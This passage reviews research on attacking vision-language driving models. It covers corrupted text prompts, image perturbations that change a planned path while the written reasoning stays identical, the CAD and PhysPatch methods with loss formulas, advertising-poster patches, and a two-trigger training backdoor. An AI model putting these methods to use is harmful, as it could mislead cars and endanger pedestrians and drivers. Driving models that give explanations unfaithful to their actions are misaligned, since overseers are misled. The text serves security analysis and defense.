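In the open-loop test, the researchers used 195 recorded driving samples and tried up to 100 corruptions on each. The attack succeeded if any one of them worked. The model's path never moved a car. If each corruption works with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{100}$$

A corruption that works once in a hundred tries would therefore succeed in 63% of samples. This is why the researchers call the open-loop rate an upper bound. It measures what an attacker could do with time to search, while the model in a moving car has to produce a new path several times a second.

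The closed-loop test used 50 simulated clips and applied one new random corruption to the text at every step, without searching for an effective one. The car followed the resulting path, which changed its next camera images. A path attack succeeded if, for at least four consecutive steps, the car was at least half a meter farther from the recorded route than it had been with clean text. In the open-loop test, a path attack succeeded if the corruption added at least one meter to the predicted path's average error.

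The success rates, in percent, were:

| Target | Open loop, Alpamayo 1 | Open loop, Alpamayo 1.5 | Closed loop, Alpamayo 1 | Closed loop, Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the reasoning | 76–89 | 42–63 | 48–62 | 40–44 |
| No reasoning at all | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Path | 34 | 12 | 72 | 48 |

The 89% figure for reasoning in the paper's abstract is an open-loop result, for the relation between the object and the car. The abstract reads as if both this figure and the 72% for the path came from closed-loop simulation, but the highest closed-loop figure for reasoning in the main text is 62%. An appendix gives much higher closed-loop rates at what should be the same setting, 78% to 90% for Alpamayo 1 and 76% to 82% for Alpamayo 1.5, and the paper does not explain the difference.

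The path rate is higher in the closed-loop test than in the open-loop test because small errors add up and the car has many chances to drift during each run. The open-loop test gives an upper bound only for a single answer about a fixed scene. The closed-loop test's lower threshold explains only part of the difference. With a one-meter threshold, the closed-loop rates fall to 58% and 34%, still well above the open-loop rates.

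Some of the closed-loop drift may also be due to chance. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract a clean run's deviation to allow for simulator randomness, but a second clean run would not follow exactly the same route. Without a comparison of two clean runs, it is hard to tell how many of the 36 successes among Alpamayo 1's 50 clips came from the corrupted text.

### Collisions and leaving the road

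The attacks made far more cars stray than crash. In the closed-loop test, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added about three or four collisions across the 50 clips.

The results for leaving the road are harder to interpret because Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and corrupted text sometimes made it do so less often. The researchers rightly do not count this as an improvement, since the model was already unstable. When cars did leave the road or enter the wrong lane, they did so 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average with corrupted text. An analysis of the moments before incidents includes six clips in which Alpamayo 1 left the road and two in which Alpamayo 1.5 did.

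In the open-loop test, the researchers checked whether the predicted path would have hit another road user. Among samples with a successful path attack, the collision rate rose from 9.8% to 15.6% for Alpamayo 1 and from zero to 10.7% for Alpamayo 1.5. These are small numbers of scenes, roughly four for Alpamayo 1 and two for Alpamayo 1.5. Successful attacks on the overall content of the reasoning did not raise the collision rate for either model.

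### Malicious instructions that had little effect

Teymoorianfard and colleagues also gave the model malicious instructions with correct spelling. They wrote ten versions, half obvious and half plausible, aimed at different parts of the reasoning. The model mostly ignored them. Its predicted path was off by an average of 0.93 meters with a neutral instruction and 0.84 to 0.88 meters with the malicious ones. Its reasoning also changed little, by 0.12 to 0.15 overall on a scale from 0 to 1.

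Once the researchers corrupted the spelling, the meaning of the original text made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. Attacks on the path succeeded in 33.6% of samples when the original text was neutral and 35.0% when it was malicious. For attacks on the overall content of the reasoning, the rates were 83.6% and 81.8%.

This goes against the common belief that such models fail because they obey whatever they read. That belief fits CHAI, where GPT-4o noted the danger ahead and then followed the sign. But GPT-4o is a general-purpose model trained extensively to follow instructions. Alpamayo learned to drive from recorded trips, which may have given it little reason to learn to follow text that contradicts what its cameras show. Corrupted spelling could still disrupt it, because the text no longer resembles what it saw in training. The experiments don't test this explanation.

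The comparison also favors the corrupted text. Each well-spelled malicious instruction got one try per sample, while the corruptions got up to 100. The closed-loop test, in which a single corruption per step had an effect, did not include well-spelled malicious instructions. None of the ten versions came from a search for effective wording like the one in CHAI. There is good evidence that Alpamayo does not readily obey a hostile sentence, but weaker evidence on whether bad spelling is more dangerous than a carefully chosen command.

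This result shows that a defense must do more than detect commands. A layered text filter such as Guarded-V2X checks for hostile content, but a harmless instruction with scrambled letters contains none.

### Retraining and spelling correction

Alpamayo 1.5 resisted the attacks better than Alpamayo 1 on most measures. Teymoorianfard and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning explains this improvement but also made successful attacks more dangerous. In samples where corrupted text at least doubled the length of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning, the collision rate rose by five percentage points, whereas it fell for Alpamayo 1. Longer reasoning also delays the answer, since the time needed is proportional to the number of tokens.

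The evidence for a dangerous side effect is weak, because the attack lengthened the reasoning that much in only about 20 of Alpamayo 1.5's 195 samples, where five percentage points is about one scene. Reinforcement learning may not fully explain the better resistance. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data. Isolating the effect would require testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

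ReasonBreak proposes a defense in which a simple program cleans up the text before the model reads it. The program puts everything in lower case, removes stray symbols and extra spaces, replaces misspelled words with the closest match from a small fixed vocabulary, and restores basic formatting. This takes almost no time, unlike correction by a language model. The program cut the attacks' success rate on the overall content of the reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%.

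A rate of 42.8% is still high for text that the program has supposedly repaired. Perhaps the program missed some errors, or the model reacted to the changed formatting. The model's reasoning may also vary between tries with identical text. If so, some of the original 83.6% was also ordinary variation. A hundred tries with clean text would show whether this happens.

The filter's small vocabulary suits a fixed prompt. Messages from other vehicles would contain street names and unusual events, which the filter might "correct" into something else. They would also be longer, and path attacks succeeded more often with longer text, rising from 15% of samples with 12 tokens to 53% with 51 tokens. Teymoorianfard and colleagues did not test the filter against an attacker who knows how it works, and it does not stop false messages that are spelled correctly.

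### How loosely the reasoning and the path connect

NVIDIA designed Alpamayo so that its reasoning would guide its path. When the text commands were corrupted, Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in the reasoning and changes in the path. Often the explanation changed but the path did not, and sometimes the path changed a lot while the explanation stayed nearly the same. The parts of each explanation changed together, so the new text was still coherent, and a reader would have had no obvious sign that it no longer matched the driving.

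The mismatch between reasoning and action also occurs without an attacker. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (2026) examined 300 outputs of Alpamayo-R1 across 100 scenarios and found an average consistency of 48.3% between the two.

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber found a stronger link by replacing the model's own reasoning with text they had written and leaving everything else unchanged. On an empty simulated road, Alpamayo 1.5 traveled 20 meters less in 5.9 seconds when they replaced its reasoning with text about a car in the way. The same kind of replacement moved Alpamayo 1's predicted path only a third to a fifth as much. The tests probably exaggerate the effects because they ran in CARLA, whose images differ from the real ones in Alpamayo's training data. A model that has trouble with the images may rely more on the text.

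These findings are compatible because the reasoning and the images can both influence the path, and the reasoning's influence need not depend on what its words mean. In another driving model, ORION, Nguyen and colleagues inserted reasoning that had earlier accompanied braking, which shortened the predicted path by 0.44 meters on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by almost as much (0.43 meters), and repeating a single common word shortened it by nearly twice as much (0.85 meters).

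### The same words with a different path

In November 2026, Feng, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Say the Same, Act Differently* that an attacker can exploit this gap. They changed the camera images so that Alpamayo 1.5 planned a collision while its written reasoning stayed identical word for word.

The method relies on the fact that the reasoning and the path come from the same internal state, a long list of numbers. Turning that state into words discards most of its detail, so many slightly different states produce the same sentence. The path decoder still reacts to the differences. Feng and colleagues first find the direction $a$ in which a small change to the state moves the path most. They then remove the part of $a$ that would make the original words less likely:

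$$d = \frac{(I - P)\,a}{\lVert (I - P)\,a \rVert}$$

Here $I$ leaves a direction unchanged, and $P$ extracts the part that affects the words, according to two measures of how stable the model's original text is. On average, that part of $a$ had 1.87% of the length of $a$. Moving the state along $d$ therefore changes the path almost as much as moving it along $a$, but barely affects the text.

The attack adjusts the image pixels in 200 small steps. Each step pushes the path away from the original, keeps the original words likely and moves the internal state along $d$. In 81 of 154 recorded scenes (52.6%), the model switched from a safe path to one that caused a collision, while its reasoning stayed identical. When the attacker could change only a patch of road in the two forward camera views, this happened in 35.1% of scenes.

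An attack that ignored the text produced nearly as many colliding paths in total, but it also changed the reasoning in about nine-tenths of cases, and only 4.5% of scenes had a new collision with the reasoning intact. Penalizing changes to the text raised this to 48.7%, and the difference from the 52.6% achieved with the special direction could be due to chance. The special direction helps to explain why the attack works and keeps the text more stable, but an attacker could do almost as much damage without it.

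Feng and colleagues had full access to the model's internals, which a roadside attacker would normally lack. They designed a separate patch for each scene, inserted it digitally, and scored paths against the recorded movement of other traffic. No car drove the altered paths. The experiment is strong evidence that a model's path can change even when its reasoning does not, but it provides little evidence about how easily someone could cause a crash on a road.

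ReasonBreak also measured how well Alpamayo's explanations predict its planned path when there is no attack. Another language model read only the explanation for each of 1,181 scenes and predicted whether the planned path would bring the car to a stop. It was right in 84.3% of scenes, compared with 75.5% for always answering "no". The most common explanation, about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 scenes, with planned paths ranging from 10 to 208 meters.

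### When an honest car sends a false intent

None of these experiments included messages between vehicles, so any consequence for V2X is inferred. SafeCoop's cars already send one another text from their own reasoning, including what they intend to do. If Alpamayo's reasoning were sent as such a message, an honest sender could still send a false message.

Suppose car A is waiting to turn left across the path of car B. A's model generates a sentence saying that A will yield, and A signs it and sends it to B. But an attacker has altered A's camera input, and A's path decoder produces the turn anyway. The message is false even though it accurately reports the model's reasoning. It also has a valid signature, contains no command, and agrees with A's earlier messages. The same mismatch may occur without an attacker. Feng and colleagues cite Foutter and colleagues (2026), who observed Alpamayo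 1.5 generating text that said it would yield while it steered without slowing down.

Vehicle A could check its explanation against its planned path before sending it, but the check would often flag normal driving. In Feng and colleagues' test, when the language model predicted from the explanation that the car would stop, the planned path did not end in a stop 36% of the time. Some of those cars were waiting at a red light and moved off within the path's 6.4 seconds, so the explanation was true but left out what came next.

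Sending the path as numbers, and treating the sentence as a comment on it, would be safer. Feng and colleagues likewise conclude that a safety monitor has to check the path directly. If A's model planned to turn, B would then receive the turn even if the model's written reasoning described a different maneuver. The path would still be only A's latest plan, and A could replace it at the next planning step, before B had time to react.

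## Altered images that make a driving model report a false scene

Feng and colleagues altered camera images so that Alpamayo's path changed while its written reasoning stayed the same. Other image attacks make a model describe the scene falsely, such as by reporting a clear road where a pedestrian is crossing, or a stop sign where there is none. Unlike the signs in the CHAI experiments, these images need no readable text. A person may see only faint noise or a strangely colored poster.

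### What AutoTrust measured in 2024

*AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on questions about photographs of driving scenes. Four were specially trained for driving, while LLaVA-v1.6 and GPT-4o-mini were general-purpose models. The benchmark has more than 18,000 questions and also covers privacy and fairness.

Two of its safety tests added noise to the image, changing each color value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. In one, the attacker had full access to the model and tuned the noise to it. In the other, the attacker tuned the noise to a Llama model and showed the altered images to the other models. Two more tests left the image unchanged and added text before the question, either a false statement about the scene or an instruction to do the task badly.

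On one of the five sets of questions, the models answered these percentages correctly:

| Model | No attack | Noise tuned to this model | Noise tuned to Llama | False statement | Malicious instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7 | Not tested | 75.1 | 51.8 | 75.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 73.6 | 0.0 | 71.0 | 56.7 | 74.4 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 68.5 | 13.2 | 69.2 | 41.8 | 68.0 |
| DriveLM-Challenge | 62.8 | 32.3 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 63.1 |
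| Dolphins | 27.7 | 0.8 | 28.7 | 19.0 | 33.8 |
| EM-VLM4AD | 20.0 | 22.6 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 21.0 |

Noise tuned to LLaVA made it answer every question wrong, but noise tuned to Llama changed no other model's score by more than four points. Hua and colleagues rate EM-VLM4AD as the most resistant to tuned noise, but it was also the weakest model without an attack. Guessing would get about 25% on questions with four options, like the benchmark's printed example, and a model that makes so little use of the image loses little accuracy when the image changes.

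False statements lowered scores far more than malicious instructions did. On another set of questions, false statements cut DriveLM-Agent's score from 53.0% to 7.3%. The comparison is uneven because each false statement contradicted the correct answer to its question, while the instructions were general. Even so, the models often answered in line with a false sentence when the photograph contradicted it, which is a concern for cars that read each other's messages.

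These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But they show the problem that later attackers had to solve, which is that someone at the roadside normally can't tune noise to the internals of a passing car's model.

### How CAD moves an image toward a false description

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2025) introduced an attack called CAD, for cascading adversarial disruption. The attacker has no access to the victim model and can't send it test images, so they develop the attack on the public model CLIP, which converts images and sentences into lists of numbers. An image and a sentence that describes it get similar lists.

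Suppose the camera shows a red light. The attacker has GPT-4o start from a wrong decision, such as driving on, and work backward to a wrong prediction and a wrong observation that would justify it, such as a green light. Joined together, these make a coherent false account of the scene, $\hat{y}$. The attack then adjusts the pixels by an amount $\delta$ so that CLIP's numbers for the image $x$ move closer to its numbers for the false account:

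$$L_{\text{story}} = 1 - \cos\big(E_v(x+\delta),\, E_t(\hat{y})\big)$$

Here $E_v$ and $E_t$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and the cosine measures how similar their outputs are. A second term, $L_{\text{risk}}$, uses two short descriptions, one of a safe driving scene and one of an unsafe scene. It pushes the image toward whichever description fits the original worse, so a dangerous scene starts to look safe. A third term moves the altered image away from the original in CLIP's representation:

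$$L_{\text{difference}} = \cos\big(E_v(x+\delta),\, E_v(x)\big)$$

The attack minimizes a weighted sum of the three, in 160 steps, while keeping each pixel change below a fixed limit:

$$L = 0.75\,L_{\text{story}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{risk}} + 0.75\,L_{\text{difference}}$$

An altered image can work on a model the attacker has never seen if that model's image encoder represents scenes in a similar way to the encoder the attacker used. The language part of a driving model gets its information about a traffic light from the encoder's output. If that output resembles the output for a green light, the model can reason correctly from it and wrongly decide to drive on.

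The paper illustrates the method with a red light reported as green, but it gives no success rate for traffic lights. It does report lower overall scores. Dolphins fell from 44.9 to 34.7 on its own benchmark, and GPT-4o fell from 47.6 to 33.9 on the same questions. DriveLM fell from 53.6 to 46.3, but its accuracy, one of the five measures behind that score, stayed at 70%. CAD therefore made the models' answers worse overall, but did not necessarily make them report the false story the attacker had written.

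Wang and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA with LMDrive, a driving model whose output controls the car. Under attack, the driving score fell from 49.3 to 40.0, averaged over three sets of runs. In one example, the car left a straight road and hit a fence. The attack may have had less effect because it did not alter LMDrive's lidar input.

### Thirty-six runs with small robots

In the best-known result for CAD, the attack reduced the share of runs that real vehicles finished without a collision from 72.22% (13 of 18) to 11.11% (2 of 18). The paper's abstract describes this as a drop in route completion, but it is a different measure from the share of the route completed in CARLA.

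The test used two small research robots, a JetBot and a LIMO, on a hand-built track. Each robot drove each of three routes three times with the attack and three times without it. Dolphins processed the camera images and output commands such as "keep going straight", which a Llama model converted into wheel speeds and steering angles. With the attack, JetBot's successful runs fell from seven of nine to two, and LIMO's from six of nine to none.

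For this test, Wang and colleagues printed the altered pixels as patches and attached them to two objects on a toy-sized obstacle course, a stop sign and a second LIMO robot blocking the way. They did not limit how visible the patches could be. The JetBot drove past the stop sign, and the first LIMO drove into the second.

If the patches had no effect and all runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 experiments. The patches almost certainly had an effect, but it may have come from covering part of the stop sign or the obstacle rather than from their pattern, because there were no runs with a meaningless patch of the same size. The robots also failed in more than a quarter of the runs without an attack.

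An earlier attack by several of the same researchers was tested on a larger vehicle but needed much more access. In *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) digitally added noise to the camera input of a test vehicle running Dolphins. The vehicle left its route in seven of ten runs with the noise and in none of ten without it. It issued a warning and braked within half a second in only two of those seven. Anyone who can rewrite the camera data inside a car could probably interfere with the car in simpler ways, so the printed patches are the more realistic threat.

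The defenses tested against CAD had mixed results. Removing noise from the image raised LMDrive's driving score under attack from 40.0 to 47.5, close to its normal 49.3, but helped DriveLM very little. JPEG compression, which had almost eliminated the pixel attack in the trust boundary study, lowered Dolphins' score from 34.7 to 31.8 because it also removes detail the model needs. These tests used digital noise, and the paper reports no defense against the printed patches.

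### A stop sign that isn't there

In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to make models report a stop sign that wasn't there. A car whose model does so may brake where the driver behind doesn't expect it.

This method also uses CLIP, but compares the image with another image instead of a sentence. The attack uses GPT-4o to suggest a surface where someone could plausibly attach a patch, and an image generator to draw the scene the attacker wants the driving model to report. In 300 steps, it adjusts the patch's shape and content until three versions of CLIP represent the patched photograph much like the drawing. The patch covers about 1% of the image.

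The researchers took 992 street photographs without stop signs and asked 12 general-purpose models which object was most likely to affect the car's next decision. No model reported a stop sign in the unpatched photographs. When a patch was added, the attack's success rate was 40.3% for GPT-4o, 25.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-max, the lowest of the 12. A defense designed to find patches cut GPT-4o's rate to 16.8%, while JPEG compression cut it only to 33.9%.

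All of these rates come from digitally altered photographs. The attack calculated a separate patch for each photograph, starting from the surface already in the picture and changing its color values by at most 16 out of 255. Such a patch is hard for a person to notice, but a printer, a camera or a change in daylight could easily alter colors by that much. Guo and colleagues tried printed patches in ten real scenes, and they show one success but give no success rate. PhysPatch is good evidence that a small patch can put a false object into a model's description, but weak evidence that a printed patch would do so for a moving car.

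### Altered posters and three driving models

Posters avoid some of these problems because they can be conspicuous. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put patches on simulated advertising panels in CARLA and tested the driving models Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD.

In the first of two scenes, a car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walks across. The patch fills a one-square-meter panel on a bus shelter. In the second, a car drives at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier. A patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier.

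The attacker can query the model but can't see inside it. The search starts with a patch of random colors and tries small random changes in opposite directions. It repeatedly adjusts the patch in the direction that brings the model's answer closer to a chosen false one, such as that the road is clear. The paper reports about 6,000 queries per patch, but it also says the attack tested each candidate under five variations in position, brightness and contrast, which would make the actual number about 30,000.

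| Model | Unsafe advice, no patch (%) | Unsafe advice at the crossing (%) | Unsafe advice on the highway (%) | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch (%) | Pedestrian mentioned, patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8 | 73.1 | 79.2 | 92.3 | 21.2 |
| OmniDrive | 5.1 | 71.8 | 75.6 | 89.7 | 34.8 |
| LeapVAD | 6.3 | 68.4 | 81.7 | 94.6 | 48.2 |

Each figure is a share of video frames sampled every half second. The errors typically lasted six to eight frames in a row, or about three seconds, so a car that waited for the same result in several frames would still be wrong. The false descriptions were also fluent. Dolphins described a clear road and left out the pedestrian.

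Under attack, LeapVAD, which has a separate step for listing critical objects, mentioned the pedestrian more often than the other models did, in 48.2% of frames. But it gave unsafe advice at the crossing in 68.4% of frames, so it did both in at least 16.6%. Some of these mentions may not show that it detected the pedestrian, because the test only searched for words such as "pedestrian" and would also have counted a sentence denying that anyone was there.

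The paper describes its tests as closed-loop, but it reports the models' advice rather than collisions, and it does not give the number of trials. Fernandez and colleagues did not print the patches, and they leave a physical test on a closed course to future work.

*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, October 2026) presents a newer attack that alters the moving parts of driving videos to disrupt the continuity between frames. On one dataset, the attack changed Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions in 84.2% of cases and Dolphins' descriptions in 46.2%. The study measured change by how many words the old and new descriptions shared, so an accurate description in different words could also count as a successful attack.

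### A backdoor needs access to the training data

A backdoor attack alters the model during training, rather than altering the input to a finished model as the attacks above do. The attacker adds examples to the training data that teach the model to give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears.

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, April 2026) combined two triggers, graffiti on a wall and a question translated from English into another language. With 2.5% to 10% of the training examples poisoned, the larger of two models gave the attacker's answer in 90% of cases when both triggers were present, and never without the triggers. All the success rates for single settings are multiples of 5%, so each may come from only 20 test cases.

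The graffiti contributed little. By itself it worked in 30% of cases on the smaller model and 11.67% on the larger one, while the translated question alone worked in 85% and 95%. Even after poisoning the training data, an attacker would therefore achieve little with graffiti without also controlling the language of the question. The models answered questions but did not drive. The defense is also different, because removing a poster from the street doesn't remove a backdoor, and a carmaker has to check where its training data came from.

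### The honest sender

If a driving model also writes messages to other cars, an error caused by an altered image can reach cars whose cameras never captured that image. Suppose car A approaches the crossing with the patched bus shelter, while car B approaches from a side street with no view of the crossing. A's model fails to detect the pedestrian and writes that the road is clear. A signs and sends the message, so B receives a false report from a car that nobody has tampered with.

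As with an honest car's false intent, checks on A's identity and motives find nothing, because A is a genuine participant that isn't trying to deceive and may have a long record of accurate reports. Comparing the message with A's previous ones may not help, since the error can last for several seconds. B's own camera could reveal the error only once B can see the crossing.

Asking other cars could even make matters worse. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, from April 2026, examined whether patches made for one driving model work on another. According to a summary by Bin Jahlan and colleagues, it found that patches transfer strongly between Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, especially between models that share a CLIP-based image encoder. Three uncompromised cars passing the same bus shelter might therefore all report a clear road. A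 majority vote would then confirm the error without any forged identities, and might lead B to discount a correct report from a fourth car that detected the pedestrian.

A's message would still count as misbehavior under ETSI's definition, which includes false information sent by accident. But revoking A's certificate would punish the wrong party and leave the poster in place to mislead the next car. If an authority sorted reports by place as well as by sender, a cluster of false descriptions around one bus shelter could point to the cause. A could also check its description against lidar before sending it. This would reveal the pedestrian missing from the description, but not a traffic light reported in the wrong color.

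No published study appears to have tested the whole chain, in which an altered object on the road deceives an honest car, whose written message then changes how another car drives. The patch studies end with the deceived model's answer or its own driving. SafeCoop tests only the later steps, because its attacker changes the message while the sender's camera images remain genuine. Gao and colleagues note that earlier defenses for shared sensor data don't carry over directly to cars that communicate in language.

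Among studies of shared sensor data, the one by Yu and colleagues is closest to the case in which an honest sender is deceived. In their attack model, the receiving car's own data can be false without the car detecting it. But the attacker changes the features computed from the car's laser scanner data, not an object on the road, and the vehicles exchange no text. Zhang and colleagues showed with their PosePert attack that false shared features can make another car brake hard, but in that attack the attacker is the sender.

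The success rate of the whole chain is hard to predict from these parts. A's model might leave out the pedestrian without stating that the road is clear, and B would then have no less information than it would without a message. B might also slow down at a blind corner whatever A reports. CARLA already has the components needed for a test. An experimenter could put the patched panel in A's view and hide the crossing from B, then compare B's collisions when A sends its false description, an accurate one or nothing.
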